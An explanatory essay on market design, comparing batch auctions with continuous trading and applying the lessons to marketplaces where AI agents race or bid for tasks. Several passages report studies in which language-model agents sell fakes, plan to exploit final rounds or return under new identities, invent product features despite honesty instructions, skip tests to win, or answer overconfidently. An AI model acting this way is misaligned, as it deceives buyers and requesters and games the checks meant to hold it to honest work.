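In most intervals this works much like continuous trading. Often nobody trades, and if only one investor wants a few shares, they buy them at the lowest offer. It works differently when news sets off a burst of orders.

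### One outdated offer in two markets

Suppose the outdated offer in the earlier trading example is for 100 shares, priced at $10.01 each but now worth $10.10. Four trading firms, each as fast as the market maker, try to buy them.

In a continuous market, the market maker withdraws the offer in time once in five tries and otherwise loses $9, so it loses $7.20 on average.

In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to withdraw its offer. If the news comes 40 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond interval, a fast computer has plenty of time to do so in the remaining 60 milliseconds, and the market maker loses nothing.

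A small speed advantage matters only if the news comes just before the end. Suppose the four firms react in 1.00 milliseconds and the market maker in 1.01. The firms' orders make the deadline and the market maker's withdrawal misses it only if the news arrives between 1.01 and 1.00 milliseconds before the end, which happens with one piece of news in 10,000. This lead of 0.01 milliseconds is about the typical winning margin in London's trading races.

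Even then, the firms must outbid one another. Suppose four firms each want all 100 shares and bid $10.06, $10.08, $10.09 and $10.09. The price settles at $10.09, the two highest bidders get 50 shares each, and the market maker loses $1 instead of $9. If two firms bid the full $10.10, the market maker loses nothing.

Batching also removes most of the value of larger speed advantages. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) describes a $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. That saves about 1.5 milliseconds each way, which would matter for about 1.5% of news in a market that processes orders in 100-millisecond batches.

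The protection depends on having several bidders, because a firm that is alone in an auction can buy at close to the outdated price. According to *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, a 2020 model of such duels, a firm is more likely to be alone when auctions are more frequent. In the more pessimistic model of Haas and Zoican's *Discrete or continuous trading?* (2016), market makers post too many offers that go out of date before the auction, so batch auctions can make trading more expensive unless they are particularly frequent or infrequent.

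### What happened when Taiwan stopped batching

On March 23, 2020, Taiwan replaced its five-second auctions with continuous trading, keeping auctions only at the open and close. Indriawan and colleagues compared Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with similar Korean ones. The amount that prices moved against market makers in the 15 seconds after a trade rose by 36.4%, as the theory predicts. The average cost of trading rose by only 5.1%, because the part of market makers' charge that covers their other costs and profit fell by 10.9%. In less-traded stocks, the two effects cancelled out. Measures of how accurately prices reflected information gave mixed results.

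Other studies are more favorable to continuous trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites work by Lee, Riccò and Wang, who found that shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and more accurately priced under continuous trading. But the fastest traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (Citadel Securities, 2022) used Hong Kong for comparison and reported lower spreads, higher volume and more stable prices. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a stake in the debate.

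The results for large and small companies are compatible. Races are more common in heavily traded stocks, so batching protects market makers most there, while a thinly traded stock gains more from letting a buyer and seller trade whenever they meet. But the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic, and TWSE's *The Taiwan Monthly* (2024) notes that the exchange also introduced new order types. Taiwan's five-second intervals were 50 times as long as the 100 milliseconds Budish suggests, so they are weak evidence about shorter ones. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market had already improved when Taiwan shortened its intervals from 25 seconds to five.

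### The cost of making everyone wait

No one can trade between auctions, so new information can't affect the price until the next one. In Aldridge's (2026) model in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, a trader waits on average half the time between auctions, however urgent the order, and may get only part of it filled. In one simulation, traders gained 52% more in total from continuous trading than from batch auctions.

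In this model, the harm from waiting is proportional to the length of the interval between batches. With 100-millisecond batches, the average wait is 50 milliseconds, which hardly matters to someone investing for retirement. *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2022) matched the orders from a continuous market in one-second batches and got nearly the same trades and prices. One-minute batches made crashes much less severe. Both results assume that traders would have sent the same orders under either system.

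Batch auctions may also depend on continuous markets for their prices. According to Aldridge's survey, Europe's securities regulator found that 99.9% of orders in European periodic auctions took their prices from other markets. If every market switched to batches, those auctions would have to set their own prices.

### Fixed and random delays

The US stock exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). An equal delay for everyone doesn't change who comes first, so it can protect market makers only if some messages, such as withdrawals or automatic price updates, skip it. *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (2026) instead describes slowing fast connections to match the slowest. That removes the advantage of being close to the exchange, but everyone then trades at the speed of the most distant participant.

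Random delays can change who comes first. One proposal would hold each order for a random time of up to ten milliseconds. A trader who is 0.01 milliseconds faster than a single rival would then win 50.1% of the time, and one who is a full millisecond faster would win 59.5%. But a trader could gain an advantage by sending many copies of an order, since only the copy with the shortest delay has to arrive first. With ten copies, the trader would beat an equally fast rival's single order ten times out of eleven.

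In June 2016, the currency platform Thomson Reuters Matching adopted a randomized design, which its designer, Melton, describes in *Market Mechanism Refinement on a Continuous Limit Order Book Venue*. When a trader tries to take an offer, the platform collects competing orders for three milliseconds. It then puts the participants in random order and releases one order from each before releasing a second from anyone, so sending ten copies of an order doesn't improve a trader's chance of coming first.

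Because the first order starts the timer, traders have no fixed deadline to aim for. In a batch auction with a known closing time, traders have a reason to wait until the last moment to order, and faster traders can wait longer. A trader could try to start the timer early with a fake order just before scheduled news, but the fake order would use up that trader's turn in the first round.

Withdrawals skip the delay. Without this exception, collecting orders could hurt the people who post prices, because it gives more traders time to try to accept an outdated offer. A manager at the rival platform EBS raised this objection in Euromoney's *FX industry divided on randomization* and said that EBS was giving withdrawals priority for that reason.

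It is hard to tell how well these delays worked. *Has the Randomisation Experiment in FX Succeeded?* (Szalay, 2023) reports that trading on both EBS and Matching fell dramatically over the following decade. But EBS's daily volume had already fallen 46% in the year to October 2012, before it introduced random delays. A former head of trading at a bank credited the delays with keeping business on the platforms for longer. ParFX, which delayed orders by 20 to 80 milliseconds (Euromoney, *Thomson Reuters to trial randomization on FX matching platform*), stayed small. In 2023 EBS shortened its delay window from 3 to 5 milliseconds to 1 to 3 milliseconds, while Matching's owner planned to extend random delays to another market.

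### Hidden bids

In an open auction with a deadline, a bidder can wait to see the other offers and then beat the best one by a cent, so bidders compete to bid last instead of first. Sealed bids remove this reason to wait, because a late bidder knows no more about rivals' offers than an early one. A late bidder may still have more recent information, but that matters more for share prices than for most tasks agents do.

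On a blockchain, where anyone may be able to read pending messages, bidders can publish encrypted bids and reveal the keys after the deadline. A bidder who regrets an offer could refuse to reveal the key, so the platform would need to hold a deposit from each bidder.

### Batches and priority on blockchains

The Ethereum blockchain processes transactions in blocks, roughly one every 12 seconds. This resembles a batch auction, but a participant called a block builder decides the order of transactions within each block, so traders who spot an outdated price bid for an earlier place. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that traders and those who order transactions extracted $540 million over 32 months by exploiting control over that order. About half came from arbitrage, or profiting from price differences between markets.

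Selling places in the queue openly makes traders compete with money instead of faster equipment. But whoever posted the outdated price still bears the loss unless the rules send them the proceeds. Some proposed designs do this by auctioning the right to exploit the price and giving the proceeds to the people who supplied the assets.

The long interval can itself cause losses. Many blockchain markets use pools of assets whose prices change only when somebody trades, so their owners can't withdraw an outdated offer as a market maker can in a batch auction. Adadurov and colleagues compared four pools with prices on Binance, a large crypto exchange, between June and August 2026. Updating the pools' prices every second instead of every 12 seconds would reduce the average size of the price change they were exposed to by 84.5%. If price changes followed a normal distribution, the reduction would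 be 1 − 1/√12, or 71.1%. The measured reduction is larger because prices move unevenly, with no change in 73% of seconds.

Shorter intervals also create more occasions to trade. In earlier simulations that the paper cites, one-second intervals increased the number of arbitrage trades between blockchain markets and conventional crypto exchanges by 535%. Whether a shorter interval helps therefore depends on both how many more trades it attracts and how much less each one costs the pool.

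AI agents can also bid for priority. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents share a queue, and each states which position it wants, how long it needs it and what it will pay. Agents can see one another's bids but not their remaining budgets or deadlines, and they are told not to invent figures for a rival. A time limit applies however much an agent bids, so a rich agent can't hold the queue indefinitely.

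The highest bidder is not always the best agent for the job. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* examines markets in which agents bid less than a task is worth to them to keep some profit. If an agent that expects to earn $10 from a task bids $6, it loses to one that expects to earn $8 and bids $7.

Selling priority can also favour careless work if the reward is fixed. The online shop's reward is $40, and the earlier costs were $12 to write a patch and $8 to test it. A careful agent can therefore afford to bid up to $20 for the task, but one that skips the tests can bid up to $28.

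### Why exchanges rarely switch

Exchanges make money from the race because they sell fast connections and earn more when people trade more. Trading volume rose after Taiwan's switch, and Indriawan and colleagues suggest that latency arbitrage probably caused the increase. An exchange that moved to batches alone could lose both kinds of income, and impatient traders could go to a competitor that still traded continuously. By 2021 only one US operator, Cboe, had regulatory approval to run batch auctions, which it planned to hold on one of its smaller exchanges alongside continuous trading.

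Budish adds that regulators want strong proof before requiring batch auctions, but that somebody has to try them to produce that proof. Traders don't always prefer continuous markets. According to Aldridge's model paper, Europe's regulator found that between 2022 and 2025, trading shifted from continuous markets towards closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and dealers who trade directly with customers.

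A marketplace for agents would face a similar conflict if it charged operators for earlier notice of new tasks. It could also lose requesters with urgent tasks to a site without a window.

### What this suggests for agent marketplaces

The evidence above comes mostly from trading, so applying it to agents' work is an inference. It applies best to marketplaces that give each task to the first agent to claim it, because claiming a task sooner doesn't improve the work. Such a marketplace could collect claims for a few seconds and draw one at random. As on the currency platform, each operator should get one chance however many claims it sends, though an operator might gain extra chances by registering under several names. A draw would be a simple way to end the race, but it would not favour better agents.

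The windows used in trading are too short for races among AI agents. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) reports median reaction times of 567 to 730 milliseconds for agents that operate software through its screen, so a 100-millisecond window would close long before they could respond.

If agents submit proposals before one is chosen for the job, a submission window lets the requester compare offers. To counter the first-proposal bias that Bansal and colleagues found, the marketplace would need to hold back all proposals until the deadline. It should probably also shuffle them and hide their arrival times.

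When agents submit finished work, the window must be much longer, and the requester must be able to judge quality, as with the ten-second window. A ten-minute window would have let the shop's owner consider both the four-minute patch and the better one that took nine. But both passed the shop's tests, so the owner would need another way to tell which was better. A requester who can't tell may as well pick one at random. Careful agents would then win no more often than careless ones and would have no reason to use the extra time.

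The right length for the window depends on the work. *TML-Bench* (2026) tests data-science agents with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, because producing a quick first result and improving it are different abilities. A window long enough only for a first result would reward the agents that are best at producing one quickly.

Starting the timer when the first response arrives, as the currency platform does, could bring back the pressure to hurry. With a three-minute timer, the shop's window would have closed at seven minutes, before the better patch was ready. An agent could also submit junk to start the timer early. This design suits races in which everyone can respond almost immediately, but a fixed deadline is safer for longer tasks.

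Longer windows also increase wasted effort. If five equally good agents each spend $20 on a careful patch and only one earns the $40, each can expect to receive $8. At most two could enter without losing money on average. A requester who wants many candidates would do better to collect proposals first and then pay one or two agents to do the work.

Waiting can also cost the requester money. Suppose the quick patch is worth $10 to the shop and the better one $26. An owner who can always recognise the better patch gains from waiting six more minutes for the window to close only if the delay costs less than about $2.67 a minute.

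The owner may not have to choose, because using an answer and paying for it can happen at different times. The shop could install the quick patch after four minutes and decide who gets the $40 after ten. It would have to hide the installed patch from the other agents so that they couldn't copy it.

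## Rules that reward quality or penalise wrong answers

A submission window gives a careful agent time to finish, but using that time benefits the agent only if better work earns more. A requester can pay extra for quality or charge for mistakes. Both require a way to tell good work from bad, and the rules differ mainly in how much the requester has to know about the work's quality and how soon.

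### Scoring auctions

In a scoring auction, each agent offers a quality q at a price p, and the requester announces beforehand how many dollars of credit, s(q), it will give for each level of quality. The highest score wins:

score = s(q) − p

Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analysed such auctions for government purchasing. Suppose an agent needs a score of S to beat its rivals, and work of quality q costs it c(q). It can then charge s(q) − S, which leaves a profit of

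s(q) − S − c(q)

The agent earns most by choosing the quality that maximises s(q) − c(q), whatever the value of S. Stronger rivals raise S, which lowers the agent's price but does not change its quality. In Hill and Stein's model of scientific races, by contrast, the threat of a rival leads researchers to spend less time on their work.

Suppose the online shop wants a new checkout page and tests each entry on 1,000 sample orders. Each hundred orders that a page handles correctly is worth $12 to the shop, and the formula credits that amount. A page that handles q hundred orders correctly costs agent A q² dollars and agent B 1.5q² dollars.

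| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders handled at its best quality | 600 | 400 |
| Credit in the formula | $72 | $48 |
| Cost of the work | $36 | $24 |
| Highest score it can offer without a loss | 36 | 24 |

In one version of the auction, the winner only has to match the runner-up's score. A therefore charges $48 and earns $12, and the shop gains $24. If a third agent as efficient as A joined, A's price would fall to $36, but its page would still handle 600 orders.

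The shop can gain more by crediting quality at less than its real value. If it credits $9 per hundred orders, A's page handles only 450 orders, but its price drops to $27 and the shop's gain rises to $27. Che shows that the best formula for the buyer generally under-rewards quality, if the buyer can commit to it. Even a well-designed scoring auction may therefore produce somewhat lower quality than would be best for the requester and agents together.

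Asker and Cantillon (2010) compared scoring auctions to negotiating with one supplier at a time. Negotiation allows more flexibility in product design, but the auctions did better because they made suppliers compete. The auctions often performed nearly as well as the best possible mechanism.

This works only if the shop can run the 1,000 orders itself. If agents instead reported how many orders their pages could handle, each would have reason to report 1,000. EvoMap's quality index had this weakness because it relied on agents' self-reported figures. A formula also gives agents no reason to work on anything it leaves out, such as how easy the code is to maintain.

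A requester who values speed can include it in the formula without starting a race. In *Agora*, Zhou and colleagues' auction system, an agent's bid rises with its corrected confidence and falls with its price and slowness, but arriving before a rival does not in itself raise the bid. Slowness depends on the agent's tokens per second relative to a reference speed, and the penalty for it is capped. If the cap were 0.10, an agent at the reference speed would lose 0.10 and one twice as fast would lose 0.05. When confidence enters the bid unchanged, that doubling of speed would be worth five percentage points of confidence.

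### Penalties for wrong answers

Many tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong. If a right answer earns W and a wrong one costs L, an agent that is right with probability c can expect cW − (1 − c)L from answering and zero from staying silent. Answering pays only if

c > L / (W + L)

With W = $10 and L = $30, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%. The risk that a rival answers first doesn't change this threshold, however high that risk is, because an agent that loses the race neither gains the $10 nor loses the $30.

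The penalty also makes extra checking more worthwhile. Suppose an agent is 76% sure now and would be 95% sure after another minute. Without a penalty, answering now is worth $7.60 and answering later $9.50, so the agent should answer now if a rival has more than a 20% chance of answering first. With the $30 penalty, those values fall to $0.40 and $8.00, and the agent should wait unless that chance exceeds 95%.

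*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for testing AI models. A model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than t confident, and would lose t/(1 − t) points for an error. Some national exams in India already deduct marks for wrong answers, but nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks the paper reviews grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess on these benchmarks can't score lower than "I don't know", so developers who want high scores have reason to train their models to guess.

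### Watson's buzzer

In 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which is a race with a penalty for wrong answers. After the host reads a clue, the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the other players a chance to answer.

Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, estimated that Watson beat a pair of strong former contestants to the buzzer about 73% of the time when several players wanted to answer. But Watson normally buzzed only if its confidence exceeded about 50%, the threshold the formula gives when W and L are equal.

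Points are only a means of winning the game, however, and a player who stays silent leaves them for rivals. Let G be the rise in a player's chance of winning the game after a right answer, and N the change if the player stays silent, which is negative. A wrong answer costs G and also leaves the clue to the rivals, so buzzing is worthwhile if

cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N, or c ≥ G / (2G − N)

In simulations of a $1,000 clue early in the game, G was 3.25 percentage points and N was about −0.96, which gives a confidence threshold of 44%. For easier $200 clues, which rivals are more likely to answer, the threshold was 42%. The simple formula therefore holds only for an agent that tries to maximise its own earnings, not its rank. If operators keep whichever agents beat their rivals, those agents have reason to answer when they are less confident.

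After one rival answered wrongly, the threshold rose to 67–69%, and after two wrong answers it rose to 78–83%. Contestants tend to fail on the same clues, so a rival's mistake is a sign that the clue is hard. The same should apply when a marketplace reopens a task after a failed attempt, especially if the agents share a base model.

Late in the game, the confidence Watson needed before buzzing could change sharply. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last ordinary clue, worth $800, and its nearest rival had $13,500. A right answer would guarantee Watson the win. If Watson answered wrongly or stayed silent, the rival would need to answer correctly to keep any chance of catching up. A wrong answer was therefore no worse for Watson's chances than silence, so the threshold fell to zero. In another example, with $2,000 at stake, the threshold was 12% when Watson was just behind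 the leader and 65% when it was just ahead.

### Where penalties fail

An agent that overestimates its accuracy will answer when it shouldn't. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro forecast an average success rate of 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. With W = $10 and L = $30, that forecast would be just above the 75% needed to break even, but the agent would lose about $21 per answer. The requester would receive $30 for each mistake but would still have a broken checkout.

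Penalties for wrong answers also have little effect on some models. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would gain one point for a right answer, get nothing for declining, and lose a set number of points, between 0.1 and 100, for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is over 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question, even when their stated confidence was far too low to justify it, and instructing them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

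The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. An operator could do the same with a few lines of code. But all ten models still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. The threshold stopped many wrong answers, but the models were too overconfident for it to stop enough of them.

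Other studies found that models do respond to confidence and penalties, though imperfectly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence predicted when each of four models would decline to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o was too cautious, declining 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. It also cites work in which models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps, which a hurried agent might skip.

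Training can help with calibration. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that averages over many possible thresholds. In one version, a model that states confidence p receives

1 − (1 − p)² if right, and −p² if wrong

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its real chance of being right. A marketplace could pay agents by the same formula, although it would have to collect money from those that were confidently wrong.

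Knowing its past record can improve an agent's forecasts without raising its profit. When *MarketBench* showed models a summary of their earlier results, the average gap between forecast and actual success rates fell from 10.7 to 6.2 percentage points. Average profit stayed at about 8 cents per task because the models still couldn't tell which particular tasks they would fail.

Penalties can also drive away good agents. Suppose a careful agent is right 95% of the time but spends $9 on each task. With W = $10 and L = $30, it earns an average of $8 before costs, so it loses $1 per task and stops entering. Doubling the amounts to W = $20 and L = $60 keeps the break-even accuracy before costs at 75% and gives the agent a profit of $7, but the requester pays more. Agents that underrate themselves may stay out even when they would make money. In *MarketBench*, GPT-5.2 lost most of its auctions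 because its forecasts were low.

Finally, a penalty works only if the requester can collect it. An operator with $5 in its account can lose no more than $5, which lowers its bar for answering from 75% to 33%. An operator that can abandon an empty account and open another for free has no bar.

### Quality gates

Instead of charging for wrong answers, a requester can try to keep them from winning, by paying the first answer to pass a test. Suppose a gate passes every right answer and a share f of wrong ones. If an agent is right with probability a, the share of its passing answers that are wrong is

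(1 − a)f / [a + (1 − a)f]

The last column of the table below shows a race in which a hasty agent always submits first and a careful agent is paid only if the hasty one fails the test.

| Wrong answers that pass | Hasty agent, right 40% of the time | Careful agent, right 90% of the time | Race between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 3% | 20% |
| 10% | 13% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

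With a weak gate, the race produces wrong winners far more often than hiring the careful agent alone would. The race does almost no harm if the gate is nearly perfect, and it can even help. The hasty agent solves 40% of the tasks quickly, and the careful agent solves most of the rest. If their errors are independent, the pair solves 94%, compared with 90% for the careful agent alone.

Letting an agent try again doesn't reduce the share of its passing answers that are wrong. If the hasty agent's attempts are independent, that share is 13% whether the answers pass on the first attempt or the tenth. If the agent can't solve a task and submits ten different wrong answers, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets past the gate, which passes 10% of wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that the best number of attempts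 was often below ten once they counted the harm from false passes.

The same gate can also work less well on some agents than on others. On two sets of programming problems with limited tests, Stroebl and colleagues found higher rates of false passes among less accurate models. They conclude that a weak model, however many times it retries, cannot match the accuracy of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. The table assumes the same error rate for both agents, so it may understate the damage from hasty agents.

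Machine-checked proofs come closest to the bottom row. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a proof with a gap fails however persuasive it looks. Software tests check only particular inputs, and the shop's tests did not include a refund. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated attempts by language models, notes that such tests are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can pass incorrect programs or fail correct ones.

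A requester can therefore pay for the first valid proof with little risk of buying a false one, and anyone can check a proof without trusting its sender. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what the requester meant. A race may also produce a long, unreadable proof, since the checker doesn't reward brevity or insight.

### Deposits and delayed payment

When the requester can find faults only after delivery, it can hold a deposit. Cheating no longer pays once the deposit, multiplied by the chance of losing it, exceeds the extra profit from cheating.

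Lei, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers (*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, 2026). At fixed prices, sellers earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and $6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality. In one version of the market, sellers could attach an $8 deposit to an item. A buyer who received a fake could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. On these figures, honesty earns sellers more if buyers challenge more than a quarter of fakes.

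Across five runs of each version, deposits cut the average number of fake sales from 45.8 to 14.0. Sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled, partly because buyers made more purchases.

The deposit helped less when the researchers injected messages about a price war. There were 8.0 fake sales with deposits and 9.8 without. Lei and colleagues suggest that pressure on profit margins made honesty less worthwhile for sellers. But even without deposits, these runs had far fewer fake sales than the 45.8 in the main comparison. Sellers could message one another in the price-war runs but not in the main ones, so the set-up may matter as much as the deposit. The study also tested only one model, which was fairly old.

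A deposit ties up money, which is harder on small operators than on large ones. The requester could also keep the deposit unfairly, so a third party should hold it and judge disputes.

Delayed payment requires no money up front. The shop could install a patch immediately and pay after two weeks if nothing has broken. If two weeks of use expose 80% of the wrong patches that pass the tests, the share of wrong patches that escape detection falls from 10% to 2%, and the share of the hasty agent's winning patches that are wrong falls from 13% to 3%. But an agent whose patch fails loses only its fee, so without a deposit or some other penalty, it still has reason to submit any guess that takes almost no work to produce.

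### Reputation and its exploitation

A good reputation works like a deposit, because an agent that cheats risks losing future work. A requester can also read a rating quickly, which matters when a race leaves no time to inspect the offers. But the protection is weak when an agent has no record or future work to lose.

In the version of the market that had ratings but no deposits, Lei and colleagues asked their simulated sellers about their plans before each decision. The answers showed an intention to exploit the last round in 100% of cases, to return under a new identity in 63.4%, and to use the period before ratings appeared in 43.4%. These figures measure stated intentions, not fakes sold, and the questions may have suggested these opportunities to the sellers. But human sellers behave similarly. Lei and colleagues cite an eBay study in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers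 left the site.

A marketplace can close some of these gaps by charging for new accounts, requiring deposits from agents without a record, or holding back the last payments when an agent leaves. All three make entry more expensive for honest newcomers too.

Ratings also depend on complaints, and satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied language models that write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, despite instructions to be honest. The simulated platform could not check the features and received only complaints.

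Lowering a seller's rating in proportion to complaints also penalises honest sellers, because some complaints are mistaken. Suppose 5% of honest sales draw a mistaken complaint. If each round's penalty is the complaint rate times the maximum rating, and ratings recover a fifth of their distance from the maximum each round, an honest seller's rating settles at 3.75 stars out of 5. Doubling the penalty to deter liars lowers it to 2.5.

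Yang and colleagues instead ignore complaints up to a tolerance τ, set slightly above the normal rate of mistakes. With r for the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, and D for its complaint rate, the penalty is

c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

Here c sets the overall severity. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for highly rated sellers, on the assumption that buyers check their claims less carefully. In simulations with all four models, this rule did not harm honest sellers and served buyers better than the alternatives tested. However, to set τ from complaints alone, the platform needs enough nearly honest sellers to estimate the normal rate of mistakes.

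The penalty protected buyers mainly by moving sales away from sellers that lied. Sellers lied much less only when a drop in their rating came with a note telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. Explaining the rating rule in their instructions did not have the same effect. An operator whose agent profits from inventing features may have little interest in adding such a note, so a marketplace can't assume that ratings alone will make agents honest.

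### Auctions among language-model agents

Agents can also bid for separate steps of a task instead of racing to finish all of it. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built markets in which an agent buys unfinished work from the previous agent, improves it and sells it on. The agent that completes the task collects a reward if the result is right. Agents bid more for useful work, so part of the final reward reaches the agents that did the early steps.

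In one market, each agent had access to one of several document collections and bid for the right to add evidence on a question. A separate agent wrote the final answer. In another market, agents solved competition mathematics problems.

| Test | Market | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on separate document collections | 73.4% | 48.4% for a single agent with the same small model; 78.8% with a larger model |
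| Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 72.6% when a prompted model decided on further work; 69.2% for a single attempt |
| Questions that combine facts from two paragraphs | 85.0% | 84.8% for a single agent with the same small model |

In the first test, the market cost about a tenth as much per task as the larger model. The test did not isolate the effect of the auction, because the bidders had learned from many earlier tasks while the single agent followed a fixed method. With another standard learning method, the same market answered only 40.0% correctly, because its agents learned to bid too low.

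After each draft in the mathematics market, an agent seeking to submit it bid against agents seeking to check or improve it. Work continued only when an agent valued another step more than immediate submission. Because the rivals all bid on the same draft, none had to stop early to finish before another.

These markets need competition at every step. In a simulated translation task with one agent per step, the only buyer bid almost nothing, the earlier agents couldn't cover their costs, and the market collapsed. With four competitors per step, all the bidding methods worked. The markets also relied on a known final reward, and in the language-model tests, a central model rated the work or the agents to guide the bids. Gemp and colleagues didn't test malicious bidding or collusion.

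### What each rule requires the requester to know

| Rule | Information needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring auction | How good each offer is, on a scale the requester can verify | Before choosing, or on delivery if the contract enforces the promised quality |
| Penalty | Whether the answer was wrong | Before the agent can withdraw its money |
| Quality gate | Whether the answer passes a test | Before payment |
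| Deposit | Proof of a fault that a third party would accept | Before the deposit goes back |
| Delayed payment | Whether a fault has appeared in use | Before the delay ends |
| Reputation | Complaints or ratings tied to a lasting identity | Over many tasks |
| Sequential auction | Whether the final result succeeded | At the end of the task |

All of these rules still require someone to check answers, but they divide that work differently. A gate requires a check on every submission, while a deposit requires one only when a customer complains. Reputation is the easiest rule to exploit, but it is also the easiest to apply to work that nobody can test, such as advice or research summaries, because it requires the least information about any single task.

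The rules work better in combination. Paying second place or setting a deadline gives the shop's second agent a reason to keep working, but the owner still has to find out that the first patch breaks refunds. A refund test would be the simplest way to catch this, if the owner thought to add one. For faults that nobody anticipates, the owner would do better to hold the $40 until customers have used the new checkout for a while, and to require a deposit from agents without a track record.
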